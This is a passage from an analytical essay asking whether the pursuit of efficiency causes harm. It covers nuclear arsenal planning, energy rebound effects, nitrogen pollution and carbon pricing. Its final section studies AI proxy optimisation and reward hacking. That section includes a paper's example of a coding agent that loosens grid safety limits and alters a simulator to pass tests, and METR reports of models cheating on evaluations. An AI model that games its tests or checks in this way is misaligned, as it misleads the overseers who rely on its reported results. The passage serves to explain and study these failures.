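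The planners sent three weapons to a target because some would fail or be shot down. If each weapon has a 50% chance of destroying its target, three give an 87.5% chance and seven give just over 99%. For 1,060 targets, that means 3,180 weapons at three each, or 7,420 at seven. A planner who wants near-certainty will always want more weapons, and his calculation has no stopping point. President Eisenhower sent his science adviser to examine the plan in 1960 and said afterwards that the amount of overkill frightened him.

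Lynn Eden showed in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that for decades American planners calculated the damage from blast but ignored the damage from fire, though fire would often have destroyed a much larger area. They had good methods for predicting blast and thought fire too unpredictable to count. Because their measure of damage was incomplete, they asked for more weapons than their own goals required.

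The number of targets also grew to suit the weapons. The historian David Alan Rosenberg argued in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that the Air Force's growing target lists helped justify more bombs, while the prospect of more bombs encouraged it to look for more targets. According to the strategic analyst Desmond Ball, the list of potential targets held about 40,000 sites by 1980, up from 25,000 in 1974. This resembles Winner's reverse adaptation, though the planners could reply that satellites had found more sites worth targeting.

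Some of those sites were the other side's missiles, and the two countries could not both achieve their aims against these targets. Suppose each wanted two warheads for every enemy missile, and each missile carried one warhead. If America has 1,000 missiles, the Soviet Union wants 2,000, and then America wants 4,000. Both would have enough only if neither had any. Each side's request makes sense given the other's arsenal, so the problem comes from the rivalry, even though the paperwork records it as a shortage of weapons.

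### Von Neumann's crisis and Anders's gap

In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann came closer than most weapons scientists to blaming efficiency itself. He had worked on atomic and hydrogen bombs and was now a member of the Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that for two centuries faster machines had done less to save time than to spread human activity over larger areas. During the Industrial Revolution, countries could absorb the resulting strains by expanding into new territory or combining into larger units. But by 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major military defeat, and nuclear weapons completed the process by extending technology's effects to the whole earth.

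Von Neumann called technological efficiency "an ambivalent achievement" whose danger is "intrinsic". He meant that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can keep one and ban the other. Any country that secretly broke a ban could put the harmful technique to military use, which "puts a competitive premium on infringement". Only a world authority could enforce such a ban, and a world able to create that authority would already have solved its main problem. He thought abolishing war would be a better solution but doubted people would manage it. "For progress there is no cure", he wrote, and recommended patience, flexibility and intelligence.

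His reasoning depends more on rivalry than his language suggests. A more powerful source of energy threatens a country's survival only if somebody may use it against that country. Without military rivals, it could still cause accidents, but not the crisis of nations he described. He also overestimated what a ban requires. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They needed no world authority because each could detect the others' explosions and so didn't have to trust their promises. The treaty did not cover underground tests, which all three continued.

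Günther Anders looked for the cause in the human mind. In the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (roughly, "the obsolescence of human beings", 1956), he described a "Promethean gap" between what people can produce and what they can imagine or feel. People can picture and mourn one death but not a hundred thousand, even though the right equipment lets them cause either as easily. Anders thought that conscience therefore weakens as the deed becomes larger. He also denied that the bomb was a means, because a means should disappear into the end it serves, whereas the effects of a nuclear war would exceed any end and might leave nobody alive to pursue one.

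The gap plausibly explains how decent people could sit in an office and assign three weapons to a town. It explains the decision of 1950 less well. Fermi, Rabi and Oppenheimer imagined the consequences clearly enough to write them down for the government, which went ahead because it feared a Soviet bomb. Even a ruler who fully imagined the consequences could have faced the same fear.

### The deterrence reply

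The American strategist Bernard Brodie had already answered Anders's claim that the bomb can't serve an end. He argued in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that armies had existed mainly to win wars and would now have to exist mainly to avert them. On this view, a weapon can serve a purpose without being fired, by making an attack too dangerous to attempt. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but we can't know whether they would have done so without nuclear weapons. Luck also played a part. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

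If deterrence is the purpose, it should also be possible to work out how many weapons are enough. Robert McNamara's staff tried to do this in the 1960s, and two of them, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, published the results in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). Warheads equivalent to 400 one-megaton bombs, if they reached their targets, would kill about 30% of the Soviet population and destroy 76% of Soviet industry. Doubling the number would raise those figures to 39% and 77%. McNamara thought that 400 was a sufficient threat and that more would add little.

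This is a monstrous calculation, but it gives the weapons a purpose and a limit on their number, and both count against step 4 in its general form. Yet the American stockpile reached 31,255 weapons in 1967. Defenders of the larger number point out that some weapons would not have survived a first strike, and that the United States had promised to protect West Germany. A threat to destroy Moscow in reply to a border attack was hard to believe, so planners wanted weapons they could use against the Soviet army. These are purposes too, but they lead back to the contest over each other's forces, in which neither side could have enough weapons.

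Melman would have asked who gave the orders. In *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970) he described McNamara's department as the head office of a vast firm whose managers sought control of more people and factories. A story about the Minuteman missile partly supports him. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had at most about 25 long-range missiles, not the hundreds that many had feared. McNamara still wanted hundreds of Minutemen. According to the journalist David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), he asked for 950 and admitted to President Kennedy that fewer would do, but said 950 was the lowest number he could take to Congress without being murdered.

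If the story is accurate, McNamara was a powerful official who wanted to do less and could not, an example that Winner's complaining bureaucrats did not provide. But Congress and the Air Force, whose generals had asked for several thousand missiles, were what stopped him. He was, as Melman put it, captive to other men. Competition for money and office at home drove part of the arms race, and voters could in principle have changed that without any agreement from Moscow.

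### Why the arsenals shrank

The number of nuclear weapons fell for more than three decades after 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 warheads in the world in January 2025, about 83% below the peak, with about 9,600 in military stockpiles. The American stockpile had shrunk to 3,748 warheads by 2023, 88% below its maximum. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. From 1999 to 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear bomb.

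Some governments gave up the weapons or the attempt to make them. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart around 1990, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. Sweden, Brazil and Argentina ended their efforts before building any. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

Efficiency itself is the weakest explanation for this history. If it forced governments to build whatever worked best, they should have kept building after 1986, since bomb designs did not become less efficient. Instead, the arsenals shrank when relations between Moscow and Washington improved. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* traces the path from Reagan and Gorbachev's joint statement in 1985, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, to the 1987 treaty that abolished a class of missiles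 and the START I agreement of 1991. The Soviet Union's collapse then removed much of the rivalry and the money that had funded it.

Competition also explains the 1950 decision better than the alternatives do, but it explains the size of the arsenals only in combination with the planners' faulty measures and the domestic contest that McNamara faced. The physical danger to each country might have justified hundreds of weapons, or perhaps a few thousand. The rest owed a good deal to what people chose to count and who gained from counting it. But correcting the measures alone would not have ended the race, because each side's missiles would still have been the other's targets.

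### After New START

The last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. New START, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections of the other's sites a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and tensions after Russia's invasion of Ukraine kept them from resuming normally. In the repeated game between North and South, restraint lasts only if each side can see what the other is doing, and the United States and Russia had stopped meeting that condition before the treaty expired.

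Moscow had offered to keep the limits for a time. Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China, and six months after the expiry the two were not discussing the matter, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China replies that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, but the gap is closing. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, cites a Pentagon projection that China will have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, up from the 600 or so that the Stockholm institute counted in 2025. Limits that Russia and the United States could accept between themselves may not satisfy either of them once China is a third rival.

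The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and repeated the sentence of 1985. They promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations. Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Other governments are already preparing for weaker limits on nuclear weapons. President Macron said in March that France would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size, so its rivals will have to estimate how many warheads it has (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*).

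## Does greater efficiency cause environmental damage?

The critics' other standard evidence is environmental damage, which seems to follow from efficiency more directly than the nuclear arsenals did. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reports that world economic output grew by 3.1% a year between 1971 and 2018, while primary energy use grew by 2.0% a year. Over that period, the energy used per unit of output fell by about 40%, but total energy use rose to about two and a half times its 1971 level.

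Greater efficiency could lead to environmental damage in two ways. A driver who buys a more economical car may drive more because each kilometre costs less, which economists call the rebound effect. A farmer may also raise his yield with fertiliser that pollutes a river, and his figures will look excellent because they exclude the pollution.

### Jevons on coal

The English economist William Stanley Jevons gave the classic account of rebound in *The Coal Question* (1865). He thought that better furnaces and engines would use up Britain's coal faster rather than make it last longer. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, its owner makes more profit, which attracts new capital to the trade. The price of iron falls and people buy more of it. Eventually there are so many furnaces that together they burn more coal than before, although each burns less. Progress in one industry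 also stimulates others, which burn coal too.

His main example was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". In 1769 the average engine raised about 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot for each bushel of coal. By 1850 the best engine raised 80 million, about fourteen times as much, and people were using steam to drain mines, supply towns with water and drive factories.

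Scottish ironmakers cut the coal needed for a ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount, and their total coal consumption then rose tenfold. Their output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. Efficiency can't explain all of that growth. The hot-blast process that saved the coal also let furnaces use local coal and ore that had been of little value, and the railways were buying enormous quantities of iron.

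Jevons limited his argument to industry and thought that saving coal in household fires was a different matter. He called the mines "literally inexhaustible" but feared that coal would become expensive and that Britain would lose its advantage over other countries. Coal-saving inventions would not protect that advantage for long, because foreign manufacturers could adopt them too. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* points out that he failed to foresee how far oil and hydroelectric power would replace coal. His mechanism may still be right, but economies can switch fuels.

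### The arithmetic of rebound

Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, give the formula for a single service such as travel by car. Fuel use *E* equals the distance driven, *S*, divided by the kilometres the car travels on a litre, *ε*. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Because *E* = *S*/*ε*, it follows that:

elasticity of *E* with respect to *ε* = elasticity of *S* with respect to *ε* − 1

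If people drive no farther in a more efficient car, the elasticity of distance is 0, and a 1% gain in efficiency cuts fuel use by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.3, fuel use falls by only 0.7%. If it is above 1, fuel use rises. Economists call this backfire, or the Jevons paradox.

Suppose someone replaces a car that travels 10 km on a litre with one that travels 20 km, and then drives 13,000 km a year instead of 10,000. His fuel use falls from 1,000 litres to 650. It would have fallen to 500 if he had driven no farther, so he has saved 350 of the 500 litres that an engineer would have predicted. The rebound is the share that he failed to save, 1 − 350/500 = 30%. His total fuel use would rise only if he drove more than 20,000 km. (The formula is exact only for small changes. For a change as large as a doubling, the matching elasticity of distance is ln 1.3/ln 2, or about 0.38.)

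Researchers often estimate rebound from how much more people drive when petrol becomes cheaper, since cheaper petrol, like greater efficiency, lowers the cost per kilometre. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell explain why this method can overestimate rebound. An efficient car may cost more to buy, which leaves its owner with less to spend on driving. People who expect to drive a lot also have more reason to choose an efficient car, so their high mileage may be a reason for the choice rather than a result of it. Driving also takes time, which limits how much more people drive when their cars use less fuel.

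Rebound also depends on how much of a service people already have. A family that could never afford to heat its house properly will use a more efficient boiler partly to keep warmer, while a family whose rooms are already at 22°C has little reason to turn the heating up.

### How large is the rebound?

Rebound estimates tend to rise as researchers count more of the consequences. The OECD's *The rebound effect in road transport* combined 76 studies of extra driving alone. For home heating, CCCEP (2015), a British centre for climate economics, repeated an earlier best guess of 10–30%. *How to Explain the Huge Differences in Rebound Estimates* (Schütt, Jacksohn and colleagues, 2025) combined 43 household studies and included indirect effects, which arise when people spend the money they save on other things that use energy, such as a flight.

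Economy-wide estimates also include changes in prices, wages and growth. Most come from general-equilibrium models, which simulate how producers and consumers respond to one another. Brockway and colleagues reviewed 21 studies that used these models and 12 that used other methods. *Industrial Energy and Resource Efficiency Rebound Effects* (2026), commissioned by Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), reviews 17 studies of industry. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (Santetti, 2025) estimates how American energy use changes in the years after an unexpected gain in efficiency.

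| What the estimate covers | Source | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| Extra driving | *The rebound effect in road transport* | 12% in the short run, 32% in the long run |
| Households, including other spending | Schütt and colleagues | 41–52% on average |
| Industry, general-equilibrium models | DESNZ | 18–134% |
| Industry, macroeconometric models | DESNZ | 1–25% |
| Industry, statistical studies | DESNZ | 20% to over 200% |
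| Whole economies, general-equilibrium models | Brockway and colleagues | 58% on average |
| Whole economies, other methods | Brockway and colleagues | 71% on average |
| United States | Santetti | close to 100% within about three years |

The DESNZ review concluded that the industrial studies' estimates vary mainly because their methods differ. Small changes in a model's assumptions can change its estimate substantially. In one British model, the rebound in electricity use was 21% if the supply of labour stayed fixed and 47% if more people took jobs as the economy grew. Another team found a rebound of more than 100% for Scotland, compared with about 30% for the United Kingdom. Brockway and colleagues attribute most of that gap to trade, because Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales. The results also depend heavily on how easily firms can use energy in place of labour and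 machines, which economists have struggled to measure.

Santetti's approach needs fewer assumptions of this kind, but it has to infer efficiency gains from data on energy use, economic activity and energy prices. A drop in energy use during a mild winter could be mistaken for an efficiency gain, and its recovery in the next cold winter for rebound. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, thought it easy to question whether earlier studies of this type had identified efficiency at all. He concluded that there is no definitive estimate of the rebound, though simulations typically put it between 50% and 100%.

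By most of these estimates, efficiency reduces energy use, but by less than engineers predict. Total use has grown largely because there are more people and they have become richer. Efficiency helped raise incomes, which is why the economy-wide figures are higher than those for drivers. Brockway and colleagues warn that many models behind global climate scenarios leave out some of these effects, so governments may be counting on savings that won't happen.

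Stern also separates efficiency that cuts costs from efficiency that people must pay extra for. In a model by Don Fullerton and Chi Ta, a costly efficiency standard cut energy use by more than it required, because households had less money left to spend on other things. Businesses competing on price will normally look for efficiency that cuts costs, which is the kind that produces a rebound. The critics therefore have a stronger case against the search for lower costs than against getting more output from each unit of energy.

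A rebound also gives people more of something they want. Stern cites research showing that spending on lighting stayed at a constant share of economic output for three centuries, while lamps became far more efficient. If efficiency accounts for the whole fall in the price of light, that is a direct rebound of 100%. The extra light also lets ordinary people read after dark, so it is a poor example of technology that serves no human end (step 4), even if the power station that supplies it does serious harm.

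### Electricity for data centres

Data centres seem to follow the pattern Jevons described in furnaces. The International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's total, and about 485 in 2025, a rise of 17%. Meanwhile, their computing became much more efficient. Google reported in August 2025 that the energy its Gemini model used for a typical text request had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year.

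These figures don't measure the size of the rebound, because nobody knows how much computing people would have bought if efficiency had not improved. AI systems also became more capable in these years, and companies were racing to build data centres, both of which could also have increased demand. Earlier efficiency gains had largely offset growth in demand. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that computing in data centres grew by about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only 6%.

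The size of the rebound depends partly on what else becomes cheaper. Suppose electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of a calculation, and that halving the price would make customers buy four times as many calculations. A new chip that halves only the electricity used per calculation lowers the total cost by 5%. Customers then buy about 11% more calculations, and electricity use falls by about 45%. But if the chip halves every other cost as well, the price halves, customers buy four times as many calculations, and electricity use doubles.

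Brockway and colleagues note that the general-equilibrium studies all assume the first kind of improvement, in which only energy becomes more productive. Real inventions often resemble the second kind, so the studies may underestimate how much energy use grows. That growth would then come mostly from cheaper computing in general, and only in small part from saving electricity.

### What yield per hectare leaves out

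Greater efficiency can also cause damage without a rebound. The world's average cereal yield rose from about 1.4 tonnes per hectare in 1961 to about 4 in 2020. New varieties and irrigation helped, but much of the gain came from synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which by common estimates now helps to feed nearly half the world's people. The fertiliser has also spared forests and grassland, since farmers would have needed far more land to grow the same food at the old yields.

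Crops do not absorb all of this nitrogen. Rain washes some of it into rivers, and soil microbes turn some into nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas. Luis Lassaletta and colleagues calculated in 2014 that harvests contained 68% of the nitrogen added to the world's cropland in the early 1960s but only 47% by 2009. Over that period, farmers' use of synthetic nitrogen rose about ninefold, and farming became less efficient in its use of nitrogen even as it produced more per hectare.

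The lost nitrogen feeds algae where rivers reach the sea. When the algae die, bacteria break them down and use up the oxygen in the water. In the summer of 2017, the low-oxygen zone in the Gulf of Mexico covered about 22,700 square kilometres, roughly the size of New Jersey. A farmer in Iowa who fertilises his maize has no reason to want this, and he could not learn of it from his yield figures.

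From the mid-1980s, Danish governments regulated how farmers stored and spread manure, and later limited the fertiliser they could use on each crop. Tommy Dalgaard and colleagues reported in 2014 that over thirty years the nitrogen surplus had fallen from about 170 kilograms per hectare to below 100 and nitrogen leaching from fields had halved, while the country maintained its farm production. Farmers complained that their wheat contained too little protein, and the government relaxed the limits from 2016. But Danish farms had become more efficient in their use of nitrogen, so it would be odd to blame the original pollution on too much concern for efficiency.

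Nitrogen pollution is also covered by one of the nine "planetary boundaries" that Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009. These are limits meant to keep the earth about as stable as it has been for the past 10,000 years. In its *Planetary Health Check* of September 2025, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research judged that people had crossed seven of them: those for climate, biodiversity loss, land use, fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus, synthetic substances such as plastics, and, for the first time, ocean acidity. People were still within the other two, which cover the ozone layer and airborne particles.

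The 2023 assessment set the limit for nitrogen at 62 million tonnes a year and estimated that people were adding about 190 million to the land. A single world limit is open to dispute because many African farmers use too little fertiliser, and run-off in Denmark does not harm a lake in Kenya. The boundaries also measure damage without showing what causes it. Rising population and income increase the totals even where efficiency stays the same.

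### More with less

The American designer Buckminster Fuller thought efficiency would relieve the pressure on nature. In *Nine Chains to the Moon* (1938), he used the word "ephemeralization" for the way designers learn to do more with less material. He later gave the example of a quarter-ton communications satellite, which he said outperformed 175,000 tons of transatlantic copper cable. He believed good design could eventually provide for everyone, so nations would not need to fight over resources.

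Fuller was right that designers can provide a service with a small fraction of the material it once needed, and thin glass fibres now carry nearly all the telephone and internet traffic between continents. But the world's mines produced nearly four times as much copper in 2024 as in 1970, because people found many other uses for it. His argument also depends on people at some point having enough, which Keynes assumed in his argument about working hours.

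Some countries have grown economically while doing less harm in total. The *Global Carbon Budget* for 2025 lists 35 countries whose fossil carbon dioxide emissions fell over the previous decade while their economies grew. Together they account for about a quarter of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions. Britain's greenhouse gas emissions are about half what they were in 1990, and its economy is roughly 80% larger. Britain achieved part of this reduction by importing goods it used to make, but its emissions have fallen even counting those imports.

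A country can cut its emissions more easily than its energy use, because it can change its fuel. Brockway and colleagues found that energy use had fallen during economic growth in only a few countries, such as Britain and Denmark, for fairly short periods and partly because manufacturing moved abroad. Britain, Jevons's own country, got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in September 2024. It has almost stopped burning coal, mainly because gas and wind replaced coal and the government taxed and regulated its use. More efficient appliances also helped by holding down demand. Worldwide, however, fossil emissions reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025.

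Efforts to protect the ozone layer have succeeded more completely. Chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in the late 1920s. CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, which made them an improvement on the ammonia and sulphur dioxide that sometimes leaked from earlier refrigerators and poisoned people. Nobody considered what CFCs would do in the upper atmosphere until 1974, when Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued that they would destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light.

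In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, and later to end it. A United Nations-backed panel reported in 2022 that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances. It expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. People did not have to give up refrigerators. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and governments had to extend the treaty in 2016 to limit those too.

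The treaty addressed competition as well as the missing measure. Its members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so a government could not expect to profit by refusing to join. Richer members also paid for poorer ones to switch to substitutes. CFCs were easier to replace than fossil fuels because only a few companies made most of them, and those companies' chemists found substitutes fairly quickly.

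### Does a carbon price answer the critics?

Economists usually trace pollution to a missing price. The British economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that a person who harms others without paying for it will do too much of whatever causes the harm, and that a tax can correct this. Suppose the last 20 kilograms of nitrogen that a farmer spreads on a field cost him €20 and add €25 to his harvest, while towns downstream spend €15 more on cleaning their water. The farmer gains €5, but he and the towns together lose €10. A tax of 75 cents a kilogram would persuade him to leave out those 20 kilograms, but he would still use the nitrogen that is worth more than its full cost.

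Raising the price of fuel can also prevent a rebound. If petrol costs €1.80 a litre, the driver in the earlier example spent 18 cents per kilometre on fuel in his old car and spends 9 cents in the new one. A tax that doubled the price to €3.60 would bring the cost back to 18 cents and remove his reason for driving the extra 3,000 km. Santetti cites a model of Austrian households, by Veronika Kulmer and Sebastian Seebauer, in which a 43% tax on fossil fuels was needed to cancel the rebound from a 10% improvement in the efficiency of their use. Voters may not accept such a tax, since it takes away much of the saving that made the new equipment attractive.

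If such taxes work, the claim that efficiency itself causes the damage is false. The farmer would still look for the cheapest way to grow wheat, and he would pollute less because the tax had changed which way was cheapest. But economists who propose these taxes must also accept step 1, since somebody must decide how much the river matters before it can affect the farmer's search for the lowest cost.

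That decision has produced very different prices for carbon dioxide. The American government put the harm from one tonne at between about $1 and $7 during Donald Trump's first presidency, and at $51 early in Joe Biden's. The Environmental Protection Agency raised its figure to $190 in 2023. The lowest figures included only damage inside the United States and gave little weight to the distant future, while the later ones included damage everywhere. Better climate science accounted for some of the difference, but it could not determine whether the American government should count a flood in Bangladesh or how much weight it should give to people living in 2150.

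A price also can't cover a harm that nobody has discovered, and people used CFCs for more than forty years before anyone suspected the danger. *Laudato Si'* objects to treating nature as a stock of resources, and some people object to pricing it at all. Their case is strongest where money cannot repair the loss. No payment can bring back an extinct bird, so a government that wants to protect a species may do better to ban the destruction of its habitat. The objection is weaker for carbon dioxide, because a tonne warms the earth by the same amount whichever factory emits it. Little is lost by using a price to determine which factories cut their emissions first.

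Most governments now know that carbon dioxide does harm, but according to the World Bank, carbon prices covered only about 28% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025, and many of those prices were far below $190. A country that taxes its own steelmakers pays the full cost of the tax but receives only a small share of the benefit to the climate, and it may lose the steelmakers to a country without one. Even a complete measure of the harm would therefore not be enough to persuade a government that expects its rivals to ignore it. Since January 2026, the European Union has tried to reduce the disadvantage to its own producers by making importers of steel, cement and some other goods liable for a similar charge.

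## Does AI built to optimise drift from human purposes?

Engineers now train artificial intelligence (AI) systems by giving a program a number to increase and letting it find out how. The program may increase the number in ways that nobody considered. By contrast, a farmer who raises his yield by polluting a river knows that the river is there, and his neighbours can ask him to stop. Even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks, the economies and governments that rely on these systems could still stop serving most people.

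### Wiener's bottle factory

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave an early warning that an individual system could produce things its makers had not put into it, contrary to what many people assumed. He pointed to programs that played draughts by giving numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained, then adjusting the weights to match the games they had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, a program could beat its programmer, who had supplied the goal and the list of factors but not the winning play.

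Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It might bankrupt its owner by making bottles he could not sell before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learned to direct a nuclear war by playing war games, since it could not get enough practice in real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy its own country.

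Wiener wrote that if a machine acts so fast or so irrevocably that we can't step in before it has finished, we should be quite sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People often quote this conclusion without the condition. The danger depends on how quickly people get information and can act on it, as well as on the purpose they chose. An owner who visits his warehouse every Friday, for example, loses at most a week's bottles.

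The owner of the bottle factory wanted profit but measured success by counting bottles. That measure was incomplete, and a better one would have prevented the problem, so the example doesn't support the view that efficiency itself does the harm.

### When a measure becomes a target

Economists call the same problem Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British attempts to control the money supply. He observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control.

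The claim that AI built to optimise drifts from human purposes is often too strong. Suppose a school hires teachers by a test in which luck and ability account equally for the differences in score. A candidate who scores 20 points above average will typically be only 10 points above average in ability. The score overstates how good the candidate is, but the school still benefits from using the test. The test becomes much less useful if candidates drill for it, because their scores then rise while their ability stays the same.

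Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in 2022. They used one AI model to judge the quality of answers and trained smaller models to imitate its judgements. As they selected answers more strongly by an imitator's score, the original judge's score first rose and then fell. If *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the starting model's usual ones, the judge's score changed by roughly *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *α* and *β* are constants. The gain is greatest at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and disappears at *d* = *α*/*β*. Larger imitators generally did better. The judge was a program, so the experiment doesn't show where people's approval would have peaked.

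### The proxy theorem

A small example shows why the curve bends. Someone has 10 units of effort to divide between good *a*, which an AI system measures, and good *b*, which it doesn't. People's welfare is √*a* + √*b*, so each additional unit of either good adds less than the one before.

| Measured good *a* | Unmeasured good *b* | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
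| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A system that increases *a* helps people until *a* reaches 5. Increases from 5 to 8 undo that benefit, and once *a* passes 8, people are worse off than they would have been without the system. The system's own score improves with each row of the table.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a much more general result about proxy objectives, which are measurable targets that stand in for what people want but leave some of it out. They assume that people always prefer more of each good, that limited resources force trade-offs between goods, and that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under these assumptions, if at least one omitted good can fall low enough, a system that keeps improving any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push welfare below any given level.

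The table shows a limited loss, because *b* can't fall below zero. The theorem applies only when an omitted good can keep getting worse, as a debt can, and the system can push its proxy to the limit. Many real systems stop far short of that, perhaps because customers leave or the money runs out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a service that recommends videos. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but the squares of the four quantities can add up to no more than 100. The best they can do is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, it will raise each to about 7.1 and let the other two fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

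They also give two solutions. The system could pursue its proxy while leaving every unmeasured good unchanged, though nobody knows how to specify all those goods reliably. Or people could keep changing the proxy. In the table, they should reward *a* only until it reaches 5, because up to that point another unit of *a* is worth more to them than a unit of *b*. Changing the proxy works if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and does not interfere with their attempts to change its goal. These conditions are close to Wiener's, and somebody still has to notice that *b* matters.

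### Means treated as ends, and the question of catastrophe

*Autonomous Technology* described people who adjust their ends to suit their means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a mathematical counterpart for AI. Suppose a system earns 100 points for finishing a project and each project takes 100 days, so it averages 1 point a day. To encourage preparation, its designer also gives it 5 points for every day a project is ready to finish. The system can then earn more by keeping a project ready forever and never finishing it, which earns 5 points a day.

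The designer valued preparation at only a twentieth of the end goal, but the system can collect the preparation bonus every day. Limiting the bonus to one per project would remove the problem, so the result shows the danger of careless scoring but doesn't show that every reward for a useful step leads to disaster.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when a bad proxy becomes dangerous as well as wasteful. They argue that a sufficiently capable system will tend to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that judges it only by outcomes. In their example, an electricity company tells a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software by itself) to reduce the number of outages and pass regular simulation tests. Most outages occur because safety equipment shuts lines down, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then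 alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid would be safer with an incompetent agent, which could do neither of these things.

Their main theorem concerns the information a designer must supply about what people want:

information needed ≥ *D*/*p*

Here *p* is the greatest chance a capable system has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* grows with the gap between acceptable performance and what a system would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. If acceptable performance is 0.5 on the paper's scale and an arbitrary goal gives 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the designer then needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

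Developers handle far more data than that. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive quantity by supposing that a single safe outcome might take terabytes to describe, and that the designer needs millions or billions of them because most will turn out to be unattainable. Their simplest version also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. People's values are more regular, since anyone who dislikes a blackout in Madrid will dislike one in Lisbon. Marklund and colleagues also consider a version that groups similar outcomes together, and argue that it could require just as much data.

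The same paper also contains a more hopeful theorem, Goldilocks' law, which holds that even a very poor proxy can do some good if the system optimises it only moderately. Developers already do something like this when they keep a model close to an earlier version of itself or stop its training early. But a weaker system also finds fewer useful things that people would have missed.

### How often do AI systems cheat?

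Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. In June 2025, METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, reported that it had found reward hacking by OpenAI's model o3 in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broad set of software tasks. It found 39 cases in 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of research-engineering tasks. The model could usually see how the research tasks were scored, which probably explains much of the difference.

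A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements almost useless for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The measurement, called the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR (2026) got very different estimates depending on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
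|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

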